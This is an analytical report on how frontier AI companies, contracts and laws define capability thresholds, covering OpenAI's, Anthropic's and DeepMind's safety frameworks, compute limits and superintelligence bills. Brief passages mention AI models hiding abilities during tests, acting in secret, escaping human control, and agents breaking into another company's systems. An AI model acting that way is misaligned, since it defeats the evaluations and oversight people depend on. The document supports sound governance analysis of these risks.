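The threshold served its purpose by prompting costly action within days, but its wording is loose, since "many" systems could mean five or five hundred. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, and that the High threshold requires AI to automate attacks, although AI might greatly help human attackers before that. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when the company had not rated any model Critical, which supports the first complaint. Astra had no part in the attack. In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

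### Which abilities the companies track

| Framework | Persuasion | Solving particular dangerous problems | AI research | Speed of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removed | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Yes | No |

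OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, when its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new framework tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns.

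Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

The persuasion trials came after both companies' decisions and give each some support. Most of AI's effect faded within months, so slow damage to public opinion may be reversible. But an AI that persuades a single employee to approve malicious code can cause irreversible damage, and this kind of persuasion seems to meet OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI still can't ignore the subject entirely, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices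 fit that code and California's law.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. It treats manipulation mainly as something a developer should show that its models are not inclined to do. Its thresholds for weapons are much more exact than most definitions of intelligence, because they specify which people the AI is compared with. A model meets one threshold if it significantly helps people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It meets another, for new types of weapon, if a team with, for example, millions of dollars could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

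Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a system. It applies when an AI is moderately skilled at acting alone and in secret, people rely on it heavily, and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to watch power instead of intelligence, since a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more permissions.

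None of the three companies has a threshold for how quickly a system learns. The closest was Anthropic's original threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which the company downgraded in October 2024 to a "checkpoint" that prompted further evaluation. Retesting can partly substitute for such a threshold. Anthropic reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, so it could notice an ability that a system had picked up in use, though possibly six months late.

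All three frameworks track models' ability to do AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind has one threshold for speeding up AI development and another for automating it. Anthropic's AI research threshold has had the most public test.

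### When Anthropic's research threshold was crossed

Anthropic's earlier policy included a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Claude had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the judgment was based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

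Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. A company now crosses the line in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, and automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

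In the second test, doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold advance. At double the pace, one year would bring an advance of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The policy compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

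The February wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic ruled out in April. Under the April wording, AI could make every researcher several times as productive and still leave Anthropic below the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Faster research improves only the methods, while the computing budget keeps growing at its old rate, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra roughly estimates ten times, because each new idea takes more work to find than the last.

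In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace because easy ideas were running out, but AI restored it, AI would have doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. It admitted that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

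Over the next four months, people who broadly agreed about how fast Anthropic was moving reached different verdicts.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI progress has sped up, but by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in a prospectus for investors | It may meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
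| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has probably not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a revised prospectus | The company has met it |

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two verdicts are compatible. The first is about one model, while the second relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on expectations is sensible here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

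METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean an advance of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for a factor of two. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these results, so deciding whether Anthropic had crossed the line required judgement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report said that the factor could plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by July.

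The duty that follows has weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's view that such promises make no sense if competitors are racing ahead. Anthropic now plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks of how its models behave. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone.

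The November verdict also exposed a gap in the wording. Anthropic promises a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. The verdict that the company had crossed this threshold was based on models that don't exist yet, so the promise may not yet apply to any model. Anthropic also promises that if it will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors will be hard to meet with OpenAI so close behind. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as the current one.

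### AGI in a contract

Large sums of money once depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Under the partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI's definition, which referred to "most economically valuable work", was so open that the board could have denied its largest investor access to a system by making a debatable judgement that it was AGI.

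The Information reported in December 2024 that a later agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. This definition is far less vague, but it measures business performance. OpenAI could meet it sooner by raising prices, or later by spending more on research, without any change in what its models can do. The definition would probably also recognize AGI late, because a model could prove famous theorems for years before anyone earned $100 billion from it.

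In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Until then, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if the panel confirmed AGI before that. A panel is harder to accuse of self-interest than OpenAI's board, but the companies didn't announce a test for it to apply, so its members would presumably disagree about AGI as experts do in public.

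The companies largely stopped relying on the definition in April 2026. Under their revised agreement, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology can do. Little money therefore depended on whether Brockman was right when he welcomed the "AGI era" that September. The change suggests that when a lot is at stake, companies find it easier to agree on a date and a sum of money than on a definition of general intelligence.

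### Computing power in law

Lawmakers have mostly classified AI models by the amount of computing used to train them rather than by a definition of intelligence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

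Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate the number. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one. The European threshold therefore covers a model that is no longer considered a leading one.

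The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can do this sum before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the answer against the number of chips the company used and for how long. A model also can't change how much compute was used to train it, whereas it might hide an ability during a test.

Training compute is only an indirect measure of capability. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose chosen measure drifts away from their purpose, and cites the American export limits on computers in the 1990s as an example. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need only 10^25 in just over two years. A fixed limit would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. A limit on training compute also misses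 gains from better use of a finished model, as when two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold, classify a model below it as posing systemic risk, and consider a company's argument that a model above it doesn't pose such risk. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027.

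Both laws use the amount of computing used in training to decide which companies must look for danger and report what they find, not as proof that a model is dangerous. In California, a large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state thus leaves these companies to define the dangerous abilities, which helps explain why the wording of voluntary policies matters. GovAI notes that such policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

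### Superintelligence in bills and campaigns

Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence has to define it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

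This is close to Good's 1965 definition, and no system met it in December 2026, because the best models still fell short of a good employee at ordinary office work. The statement doesn't specify whether "all humans" means each person or everyone working together. The ambiguity matters little in a public statement, but a court would have to choose one meaning.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that can work alone for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks, including learning, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to have these features. The ability requirement is lower than the statement's, since it covers "most" tasks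 rather than "essentially all" and a system only has to match people. Most researchers call that level of ability AGI. The bill is unusual in mentioning learning, though it doesn't specify how to measure it.

The word "superintelligence" has been losing its old meaning. Meta calls the assistant it wants to give everyone "personal superintelligence", and by 2026 some people used the word for any product that beats most humans at a few tasks. This can change a law's effect because, as LawAI points out, courts in many countries read legal terms by their widely shared "ordinary meaning". If a law banned "superintelligence" without defining it, a judge might find the word used in advertisements for a phone app. The judge would then have to apply the ban to harmless products or guess at a narrower meaning. Companies could also argue that superintelligence has been on sale for a year without causing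 a disaster. A law can avoid most of these problems by spelling out the abilities it covers, whatever name it gives them.

### Choosing a definition for a rule

| Definition | Vagueness | How a company could game it | Does it come too late? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Very low | Train a small model on a large model's answers | No, but it misses later gains | The developer counts and a regulator can check |
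| A specific dangerous ability | Moderate | Choose weak tests or settings | Depends on the margin for error | Usually the developer |
| Pace of AI research | High | Choose a favourable baseline | Yes, unless forecasts count | The developer, with some outside review |
| Profit | Low | Change prices or spending | Probably by years | The parties to the contract |
| Better than humans at nearly everything | High | Point to one remaining weakness | Yes, for most dangers | Often nobody named |

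The first two rows, compute and tests of specific abilities, are the best choices for a rule that has to work now, and they work well together. Compute is easy to check and identifies the few companies worth examining. Tests then show whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. A company that finds a dangerous skill at cyberattacks knows to isolate the model from the internet, but nobody would know what to do next after learning only that a model is "smarter than humans."

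A list of specific abilities covers only the dangers that its writers thought of and chose to keep. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list before the best evidence about it was available, and none of the three lists has ever included speed of learning. An AI that was better than people at nearly everything would presumably find ways to cause harm that no list includes. This is a good reason to keep a general definition, especially in a law meant to prevent such a system from being built.

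A ban on developing AI smarter than humans has to apply before training, when nobody knows what the system will be able to do. Officials would need something to measure, probably compute or the abilities of the previous model. A legislature could write a general definition of such AI into the purpose of the law and let a regulator set and update the measurable limits. Drinking water laws similarly aim to protect health and cap the amount of lead per litre.

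At present, the company with the most to gain or lose from a definition is usually the one that applies it. Aguilera Briones argues that an author's financial interest in a definition doesn't make it false, but should count against it as a public standard. He would ask who wrote each definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks and who can revise it. For Anthropic's research threshold, the answer to nearly all of these questions is Anthropic. Its chief executive and a designated member of staff make the final decision on its risk reports, and its board approves changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust.

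A company can benefit from announcing that it has crossed a threshold, as well as from denying it. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold while preparing to sell shares. At such a time, rapid progress might attract investors, and hiding a known risk might bring lawsuits. Outsiders can't tell how much these incentives affected the decision, because they can't see the forecasts behind it.

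METR came closest to an independent check, but Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is a real danger if the threshold matters. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence and a duty to keep it secret could check the verdict without helping competitors. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.
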